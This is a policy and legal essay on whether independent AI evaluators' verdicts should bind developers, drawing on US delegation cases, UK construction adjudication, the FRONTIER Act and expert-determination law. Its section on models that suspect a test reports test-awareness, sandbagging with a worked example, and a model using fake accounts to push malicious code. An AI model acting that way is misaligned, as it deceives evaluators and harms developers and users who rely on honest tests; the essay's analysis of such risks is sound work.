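The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) showed how light this supervision can be in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poorer households, schools and others. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews those projections, revises them if necessary, and uses them to set the carriers' rate. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely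 given", because the recommendations could not take effect without it.

On that reasoning, Congress could let an IVO recommend that a model stay off the market and let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. This would probably be lawful even if the Secretary agreed every time. For most developers, the IVO's recommendation would then be close to final in practice, though the Secretary could always reject it.

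Federal appeals courts have split over whether a private body can act first and face review later. The cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that investigates doping in horse racing and imposes penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse a penalty afterwards, but the Fifth Circuit held that this was too late. A penalty takes effect as soon as the Authority decides, unless an official suspends it, and someone under investigation may settle before the FTC reviews the case.

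In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same statute. Because the challengers attacked the whole law, they had to show that it could never operate validly. The court found that the FTC had enough supervision over the Authority because it could review penalties and make rules, including a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before enforcing anything. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's Supreme Court filing, describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC. According to the Congressional Research Service, requests for Supreme Court review of both decisions were pending in early September 2026.

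Even the Sixth Circuit's more generous approach would do little to support a statute that made an IVO's verdict final. The court relied on the government's power to review the private body's actions, and finality would remove most of that power. If Congress wants a private evaluator's finding to legally block a model, it will probably have to let an agency reconsider the merits.

Congress could avoid the private nondelegation problem, and the need for a developer's consent, by giving the decision to CAISI. Courts would then ask whether the statute gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court has applied flexibly, and whether the officials who exercised the power had been properly appointed. But Sexton warns that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, and that giving the executive branch direct control over releases would invite more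 interventions like the one against Fable 5.

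## The case for a verdict that binds until it is reviewed

A developer whose model scored 12 because the evaluator miscounted three tasks could accept a short delay much more easily than a permanent bar. Under a provisionally binding verdict, the developer would hold the model back at once and ask for a recount, and could release it as soon as the recount came out at 9. If the recount instead confirmed 12, the model would have stayed off the market throughout the dispute.

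If a verdict is only advisory, the developer can release the model while still disputing it, and if a verdict is final, it stands even when the evaluator was wrong. Requiring the developer to comply until the verdict is reviewed avoids both problems, provided that the review comes quickly and nothing irreversible happens before it. British construction firms have handled disputes this way since 1998.

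### Pay now, argue later

A client who disputed a builder's bill could once withhold the money until a court decided who was right, and a small subcontractor might go bankrupt while waiting. The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 changed this by giving either party to most construction contracts the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time.

The dispute should reach the adjudicator within seven days of the first notice, and the adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The party that started the case can allow another 14 days, and the two sides together can agree to more. The adjudicator must be impartial and may investigate the facts and the law on their own initiative. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. Unlike with expert determination, parties to these contracts can't opt out, because a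 standard scheme applies by law to any contract that lacks the required terms.

The first reported case on enforcing these decisions was *Macob Civil Engineering v Morrison Construction* (1999). An adjudicator had ordered Morrison to pay about £302,000. Morrison argued that he had treated it unfairly and that his decision should not bind anyone until a tribunal had ruled on that complaint. Mr Justice Dyson enforced the decision. He acknowledged that many people would call the timetable unreasonably tight and likely to cause injustice, but said Parliament must have known that when it chose 28 days. If a losing party could delay payment just by challenging the decision, subcontractors would again have to wait for their money.

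*Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* was a much harder test of the rule, because the adjudicator had plainly made a mistake. Bouygues was entitled to withhold part of the price of the work done by its subcontractor, Dahl-Jensen, until later. The adjudicator included that part when he subtracted what Bouygues had already paid from the full value of the work, and he ordered Bouygues to pay about £208,000. On a correct calculation, Dahl-Jensen would have owed Bouygues about £141,000.

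The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2000, relying on Mr Justice Knox's reasoning in the Nikko hotel case that an expert who answers the right question in the wrong way still binds the parties. Courts generally enforce an adjudicator's decision unless the adjudicator decided something that nobody had referred or followed a seriously unfair procedure. So a provisional decision is about as hard to resist at first as a final one, but the loser can later have a court or arbitrator hear the whole dispute afresh, with no deference to the adjudicator.

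But the court suspended the payment because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation. The money would have gone towards its debts, and Bouygues might never have recovered it even if it won the full case. English judges will enforce a decision that looks wrong because the loser can normally get its money back, and they are much more careful when it can't.

### Which mistakes a developer can undo

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and run them, and the developer can't get the copies back. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off but can't undo an attack already carried out with it. Holding a model back is easier to reverse, because the developer can release it later. On the reasoning in *Bouygues*, an adverse verdict should usually take effect during the review, and a disputed pass should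 not allow the developer to publish the weights.

But nobody refunds the costs of a delay. The smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act's IVO rules would cover takes in about $205 million in 45 days. If all that revenue came from the suspended model, the developer could lose it while waiting for a review. A 45-day hold would justify that loss only if it reduced the chance of the $20 billion incident discussed earlier by at least about one percentage point. The threshold would be lower if the developer could sell an older model in the meantime, and higher if the suspension also harmed users, such as the security firms that were using the model to repair software.

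A competitor could also release a better model during the hold. Construction adjudication suggests two ways to limit the damage from a hold. One is to set a short, fixed deadline for the review, since a developer's model may be out of date after a four-month wait. The other is to restrict only what is dangerous. An evaluator worried about a model's ability to attack networks could let vetted security firms keep using it during the review.

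The type of review also affects how often a model passes by luck. Consider again the model that should fail the 50-task test but has a 31% chance of passing. If a failed model gets a fresh run and is judged on the new score alone, its overall chance of passing rises to about 53%. If the reviewer combines the two runs and requires fewer than 20 successes in 100, the chance is about 40%. Checking the logs of the original run for marking errors would correct a developer's three miscounted tasks without giving the model another chance to pass by luck.

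### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies the obey-first principle to AI models, with a government official in place of the adjudicator. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The referral doesn't stop anything by itself, and the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on it. The Secretary can also act without a referral, which matters because the Secretary's power covers every frontier model developer, while only the largest have to hire an IVO.

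"Imminent" may be a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A model that would help anyone build a biological weapon arguably presents that risk today, even if the weapon would take at least a year to build. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, since Congress would be granting an emergency power.

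The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the Secretary decides there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, and the developer gets its chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't follow it with another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

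The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, which Rep. Trahan's office describes as the burden of justifying the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so the developer argues its case before the department that suspended its model.

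A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include an assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding on the current facts each time. The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer has met the order's conditions or the imminent risk has gone. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

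Under these deadlines, an IVO that reaches its conclusion on 1 March must refer the matter by 4 March. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 5 March, the developer has until 15 March to request a hearing. If it asks on that day, the decision is due by 14 April. The provisional order lapses on 19 April, which leaves the Secretary only about five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order issued on 18 April would last until 17 July, more than four months after the model first went off the market.

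No court can review the provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the final order is issued, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it. The judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge would ask whether the Secretary considered the important evidence and gave a rational explanation, and could uphold an order that the judge would not have made.

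Section 8 is stricter on the developer than construction adjudication. Bouygues could have had its whole dispute heard again by someone independent of the adjudicator. Under the bill, nobody outside the Department of Commerce fully reconsiders whether the model is dangerous. The developer's main protection is that orders expire, so the Secretary has to justify the suspension again every three months.

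A developer that violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, more than twice the daily revenue of the smallest developer that would have to hire an IVO. A much larger company might earn more than the penalty by keeping its model on sale, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order normally covers modified versions, so the developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under another name. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it probably wouldn't apply to a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

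The bill would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. To suspend a model for that reason, as they suspended Fable 5 in June, they would have to give the developer their evidence, meet the bill's deadlines, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might hear nothing official for weeks.

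### The Senate's unfinished draft

Senators have discussed a similar power but have not settled who would have to prove what. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

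The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. This would put part of the burden on the developer, which knows its own safeguards best. If failing to supply proof were enough to block a release, the government could act without first showing that the model was dangerous. The reported terms don't go that far and leave open whether a blocked model would stay off the market during a court challenge.

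On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on the draft were at a standstill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress in January. A bill that doesn't pass before January's new Congress would have to start again.

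### Anthropic's draft and the role of the court

In a confidential draft bill that Politico published on 16 October, Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5, proposed that the government should have to persuade a judge before it can block a model. The Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A judge in Washington, DC would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

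Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers other dangers, such as chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

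The draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act would both require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft bill counts the 72 hours from the completion of the assessment, while the FRONTIER Act counts them from the moment the IVO concludes that the risk exists. An evaluator that discovered a serious danger in the second week of a three-month assessment might therefore have to report it ten weeks sooner under the FRONTIER Act.

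The evaluator's opinion would carry little weight in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Commerce would have to argue its case separately from the evaluator's findings, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider how leaving the model available would harm the public.

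Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defends the court's role by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He wants judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, and accepts that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody uses the power. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making another suspension harder, but its experience is also evidence that the risk of abuse is real.

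Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that blocking a model has to be a "take it down first and we argue about it later" decision, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He points out that even under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer. He takes the potential for abuse seriously, especially through threats, and thinks a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be better than what happened to Fable 5.

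Cimino and the press accounts differ on whether the draft would prevent another suspension like Fable 5's. According to Stanciuc, the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves national security powers and export controls in place. Officials used an export control directive against Fable 5, so on Cimino's account they could do the same again without going to the court.

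Cimino called the draft's clause overriding state laws "not precise enough", and Anthropic has promised to rewrite it. He offered only to discuss the court procedure and the risk thresholds further.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who must prove what | What happens meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK construction adjudication | An adjudicator, then a court or arbitrator afresh | The party claiming money must prove its claim at both stages | The loser pays, unless a court suspends payment |
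| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The Secretary of Commerce, with limited court review | The Secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing; in court, the developer must show that the final order is arbitrary or unlawful | The suspension stays in force unless the order ends or a court suspends it |
| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Unsettled, though the developer might have to prove that it takes reasonable steps | Unsettled |
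| Anthropic draft | A federal judge, at the request of Commerce | Commerce must prove a foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed danger | The developer can keep the model available until the judge orders otherwise |

None of the AI proposals makes the evaluator's own verdict binding on the developer, even temporarily. Congress could provide that an IVO's referral automatically suspends the model for, say, seven days, unless the Secretary lifts the suspension sooner. That would protect the public while the Secretary reads the report. It would also invite a constitutional challenge, since the Fifth Circuit objected to the horse-racing authority's penalties partly because they took effect before any official had reviewed them.

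The best features of the two published drafts could be combined. The Secretary could suspend a model at once, as in the FRONTIER Act, and a judge could then decide within 45 days, without deferring to the Secretary, whether the danger was real. The developer would have to comply at first but would get a full rehearing from someone outside the department, as a construction firm does. Few judges could assess a cyber-attack test on their own, so the court would need its own technical expert, ideally appointed before the first emergency.

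## Can one evaluator settle whether a model is safe?

A court that appointed its own technical expert would still have to decide what to ask, and "is the model safe?" is a bad question because it combines several questions that need different kinds of answer.

For the developer whose contract lists 50 cyber-attack tasks, an evaluator can measure whether the model completed fewer than 20% of them, and anyone with the logs and enough skill should get the same result. Deciding whether the developer's safeguards are adequate to stop criminals from using the model takes judgement, and two good specialists could disagree after studying the same evidence. Deciding whether the model's benefits justify the remaining danger is a choice of values. A specialist can supply facts for that choice but has no special authority to make it.

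Expert determination has long covered judgements as well as measurements. For example, oil companies agree in advance to accept an expert's decision on whether a discovery is commercial, which depends on the expert's opinion about future prices and costs. So an expert can be asked a question that requires judgement. But an expert can settle a question only if the parties have made clear what would count as an answer, and that is harder than it looks even for the 50 tasks.

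### What a score of 9 out of 50 shows

The model completed 9 of the 50 tasks, or 18%. Unless the evaluator miscounted, that figure is exact for those tasks on that occasion. But the developer's customers probably care more about the model's true rate, the share it would complete of a very large number of similar tasks, and 50 tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a percentage, finds the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the score. For a 95% interval, it keeps every rate *p* for which

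|0.18 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 50)

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true rate by chance. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be about 5.7 percentage points, so a score of 18% would be unsurprising. True rates from about 10% to 31% satisfy the condition, so although the model has passed, the test hasn't shown that its true rate is below 20%.

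Whether 9 is good enough therefore depends on the contract. Suppose the contract lets the developer release the model if the evaluator is satisfied that the true rate is below 20%. If every possible rate seemed equally likely before the test, a score of 9 means there is about a 58% chance that the true rate is below that limit. The evaluator should then pass the model if the contract only requires this to be more likely than not, but fail it if the contract requires the evaluator to be 95% sure.

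The parties can avoid this problem by making release depend on the count itself. If they agree to release the model after 9 or fewer successes and withhold it after 10 or more, a count of 9 settles whether to release, even if it is weak evidence of the true rate. The lease in *Campbell* likewise set the price at whatever figure the chosen surveyor gave.

They can also choose a count that gives more protection. The highest score that would put the whole 95% interval below 20% is 4 out of 50. That rule would nearly always stop a model with a true rate of 22%, like the one in the earlier example, but it would also stop many models well below the limit.

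| Rule for passing | Chance that a model with a true rate of 10% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 22% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 9 of 50 | 98% | 31% |
| At most 4 of 50 | 43% | Under 1% |
| At most 28 of 200 | 97% | Under 1% |

With 200 tasks, the parties can get most of the protection with fewer false alarms, but some cases will still be close. A model that kept scoring 18% would have to attempt about 1,540 tasks before the top of the interval fell below 20%.

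All these figures are valid only if the tasks are independent and typical of the attacks the parties are worried about. If 20 of the 50 tasks depend on the same weakness, the test provides less information than 50 independent tasks would. And if real attackers do something quite different, adding more tasks of the same kind will make the result more precise but won't show how the model responds to those attacks.

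### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators have no count to rely on when they judge safety. The best recent example of such a judgement is METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

This part concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. It covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its case on eight claims, several of them hedged. One was that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour was "very unlikely". Another was that the safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have it.

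METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether the risk really was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

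METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

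How far anyone can rely on a finding that a model is low-risk depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low mainly because of what the model can't do, a regulator can infer very little from the finding about the next model, even if the developer keeps every safeguard in place.

In May, METR had reached a similarly divided view of Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising the survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence,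 including its own tests.

Anthropic would therefore have failed in May if the evaluator had been hired to decide whether the company had proved its case, but passed if the question had been whether the risk was very low.

### Turning a hedged opinion into a verdict

An expert's determination must be certain and unqualified to be binding, a rule that English lawyers associate with *Shorrock v Meggitt*. The rule is practical, because if an accountant reports that some shares are worth £10 million unless a pending lawsuit goes badly, the buyer still doesn't know what to pay.

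METR's October opinion would probably fail this test as it stands. A developer could quote METR's best guess and release the model, while a worried customer could quote METR's criticism of the evidence and demand that the developer hold the model back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both findings in its heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading describes the review fairly, but a contract can't easily attach a consequence to such a mixed opinion.

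METR had not agreed to give a binding verdict and was right to report its doubts. The certainty rule requires an answer that the parties can act on. It doesn't seem to require a confident expert, since valuers are often unsure of their figures. METR could have given such an answer if a contract had specified how sure it needed to be. It would have answered yes if asked whether the risk was probably low, and no if asked whether Anthropic had ruled out a high risk with confidence.

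Requiring only that a risk is "probably low" is a weak standard for a catastrophe, since an evaluator who is 60% sure that the risk is low also thinks there is a 40% chance that it isn't. But requiring evaluators to be confident that the risk is low would have stopped Anthropic from using some models even though METR's best guess was that they posed low risk. Until evaluators have better methods, they might have to fail every highly capable model under that stricter standard. Some people would welcome that, but others would consider it effectively a ban. The parties, or Congress, should settle that disagreement before the evaluator starts work.

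The contract also needs a rule for when the evaluator can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR faced this problem in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

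If an evaluator concludes only that it is "plausible" that a model has crossed a threshold, what the developer must do depends on the rule. The developer can carry on if it must act only once the evaluator finds that the model has crossed the threshold, but it has to stop if it must act unless the evaluator can rule that out. Either rule produces a definite result from an uncertain opinion. The second is safer, and it also gives the developer a reason to share more evidence, because withholding evidence would count against it.

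An evaluator under such a contract could still publish its doubts. It could give the verdict in one sentence, put its reservations in separate comments, and specify that the comments don't qualify the verdict. The customer would then know that the model had passed and how much doubt the evaluator had about passing it.

### Models that suspect a test

An evaluator may also reach a definite conclusion that fits the test results but is wrong about the model. AI models often suspect that they are being tested, as Apollo Research found with GPT-5.5. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the evaluator will see better behavior than users will. A model might also hide a dangerous ability by failing tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

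Suppose the model could have completed 14 of the 50 tasks but deliberately failed 5 of those 14. The evaluator correctly counts 9 successes, and the model passes. The Wilson interval doesn't account for the 5 deliberate failures because it covers only random variation, and adding tasks wouldn't help if the model kept sandbagging.

Evaluators and developers both take the problem seriously. Anthropic listed it as a limitation in its August report and accepted that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's evidence that the model was well behaved.

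In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested and saw newer models behave better. They disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, a dispute that is harder to resolve than one over a score.

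The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but if the model behaved better because it was aware of being tested, the improvement may disappear as soon as it believes nobody is checking. A contract could easily make the Institute's count of bad incidents final. Making either the Institute's or Anthropic's explanation final would be much riskier, because later evidence could show it was wrong.

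Tests can also be too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic as well as the scores.

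A pass mark fixed for one generation of models may therefore be useless for the next. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if it finds that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. However, the IVO might already have passed some models using outdated tests.

### How much the evaluator can see

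In June, METR tested Mythos 5 over the same kind of connection that paying customers use, which gave it little more than ordinary access. An evaluator with that access can count the tasks a model completes, but it can't easily find out whether the developer trained the model on similar tasks or how the model behaves inside the company.

Evaluators can hedge less when they have deeper access. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described a wider risk assessment in which it had seen enough to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is good evidence that some of evaluators' uncertainty comes from missing information and would shrink if developers shared more.

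Anthropic has since gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or commercial rivals. So it wants evaluators to study the private evidence and share their reasoned conclusions with the public.

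METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. More access had given METR better evidence, but it did not settle the question.

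The redactions would be a bigger problem if METR's conclusion were binding. Anthropic could compare the conclusion with the private evidence and decide whether to challenge it. Customers and the public would see only the conclusion and a general description of the missing material, so a mistake in Anthropic's favour would be much harder to detect than a mistake against it. A regulator or second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could reduce this imbalance. Developers also decide who gets such access, which affects an evaluator's independence.

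In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects to relying on private judgement at all while the science is so young. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to game them. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can argue over it and develop proper standards.

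Her argument is strongest against final verdicts on broad questions. A binding answer ends the dispute between the parties, which is useful when they need a price for some shares but harmful when specialists are still working out how to measure what is being judged. Her argument is much weaker against a final count of completed tasks, because counting them requires no theory of how a model might escape human control.

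### Benefits and catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have an IVO determine whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To answer that one question, the IVO would have to measure what the model can do, judge how likely the safeguards are to fail, and then decide how much benefit makes up for the danger.

The definition permits more danger when a model is more useful. Suppose two models have identical safeguards, and each carries the earlier example's 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion incident (an expected loss of $20 million). If the first has anticipated benefits of $15 million and the second $500 million, only the second passes a simple comparison of benefits with expected loss. An engineer who examined only the safeguards couldn't tell which model passes. The definition also doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefits counts, and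 the developer has a strong incentive to estimate high.

It also counts harms and benefits differently. Harm counts only if a single incident passes one of the bill's thresholds, such as $1 billion for property. If a model acting on its own defrauded a million people of $2,000 each in separate incidents, the victims would lose $2 billion and none of it would count. Benefits have no minimum, so if a million users each saved $2,000, all of those savings could count.

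These are choices about whose gains and losses matter, and technical skill doesn't help an IVO make them. The government could make more of them itself. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments and to approve each IVO's proposed methods before licensing it. A regulation could require IVOs to multiply expected catastrophic losses by ten. The $20 million expected loss would then count as $200 million, and a model with expected benefits of $100 million would fail no matter which IVO assessed it, provided the IVOs agreed on the odds of catastrophe.

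IVOs might not agree. One that put the chance of the incident at 1 in 10,000 would get a weighted loss of only $20 million and pass the model. METR's reviews suggest that honest evaluators could easily differ by that much, and no regulation about values can remove the disagreement. The regulation could specify how to produce the estimate, including the tests to run, the failures to assume and the default figure to use when there isn't enough evidence. Two IVOs following those directions should at least arrive at similar odds, even if the odds were wrong.

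## When an evaluator departs from its instructions

Directions like these make two evaluators' answers comparable only if both follow them, and a good evaluator may have a reason not to. Suppose the contract for the 50 cyber-attack tasks names the best agent program available when the parties signed it. By the time of the test, the evaluator has a stronger program and uses it because it expects real attackers to do the same. The model completes 13 tasks and fails the test, though it might have completed only 7 and passed with the named program.

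If an evaluator runs a different test from the one it was instructed to run, an English court would probably hold that its verdict doesn't bind the developer, even if the test was better. People who agree to accept an expert's decision agree only to one reached in the way they specified. If the expert departs from those instructions in more than a trivial way, which lawyers call a material departure, the decision has no effect.

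### A better test that did not bind

The law firm Nabarro, in *Expert Determination - why there is little room for movement*, breaks the test into three steps. The court works out from the contract what the parties told the expert to do, compares this with what the expert did, and asks whether any difference is material. Most of the arguments in court are about materiality.

The leading case is *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 2001. Petrotrade had sold Veba 25,000 tonnes of gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, for loading at Antwerp. The contract set a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre, required test method D1298, and made an independent inspector's result final. The inspector measured 0.8750, just inside the limit, but used another method, D4052. Veba had resold the oil to the Lebanese oil ministry on similar terms.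 Veba sued Petrotrade for damages, claiming that tests on arrival showed a density over the limit.

The court held that the test result didn't bind Veba, even though Petrotrade, the seller, had a strong defence. According to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002), both sides agreed that D4052 was more modern and more accurate than D1298, that inspectors at Antwerp customarily used it, and that the samples would also have passed D1298. Veba's representative had also watched the test.

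In *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd*, Mr Justice Cresswell (2005) quotes Lord Justice Simon Brown's main judgment: "A mistake is one thing; a departure from instructions quite another." As in *Campbell*, parties are bound by an expert's mistakes, but they never agreed to accept the result of a different exercise. Simon Brown treated every departure as material unless it was "obvious that it could make no possible difference to either party". Once a party has shown a material departure, the court doesn't ask whether the expert would have reached the same result without it.

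The trial judge in the case refused to ask whether the departure mattered, because a court would have to hold a trial about the facts to find out, and the parties had chosen a final determination to avoid one. Saidov reports that the majority on appeal accepted this practical reason.

Cresswell's own case helps explain why the rule is strict, though the construction columnist Bingham thought almost anyone in commerce would "fall about laughing" at a rule that voids a test for being too good. In that case, a company called AIC had bought a cargo of gasoline whose vapour pressure could not exceed 9.0 pounds per square inch. The inspectors used the wrong test method and certified it at 8.22. When the ship reached New York, samples from its tanks measured between 9.11 and 9.69.

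The two methods should have given comparable results, and Cresswell found that the original tester had probably also failed to follow the procedure for the method he did use. AIC had little experience with gasoline, so it could not easily have told whether the change of method mattered. Many customers for an AI model would be in the same position. They could see that the evaluator had used a different agent program but would struggle to prove that this had changed the score.

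The third judge in *Veba*, Lord Justice Dyson, proposed a different test of materiality, which was whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as enough to invalidate the determination. A significant departure of substance usually would be enough, but he accepted that a departure of substance might not be if it clearly could not have affected the result. Lapses of form or procedure with no bearing on the substance would rarely meet the test.

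Dyson's test is more lenient towards a conscientious evaluator, but it gives the parties less certainty. Under the majority's rule, a developer can often tell whether a verdict binds it by comparing the test set-up with the contract, whereas under Dyson's it also has to predict what a judge would think reasonable parties had in mind. Saidov prefers the majority's rule because he thinks finality is such a serious consequence that it should follow only if the expert complies strictly with the instructions.

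### Software the parties could not check

An expert's departure can also be material because of how it affects the parties during the process. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes a dispute between companies that shared the proceeds and costs of a North Sea oil field. Their agreement provided for three recalculations of the shares, with an expert to settle any disagreements. During the second recalculation, the expert used a different mapping program from the one in the agreement.

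The replacement software was good, and a summary of *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc* calls it "almost equivalent", but it wasn't compatible with Enterprise's program. Enterprise would have had to guess the expert's settings and could not have reproduced his work closely enough to check it. The judge held that this was material and that the expert's decision would not bind the companies.

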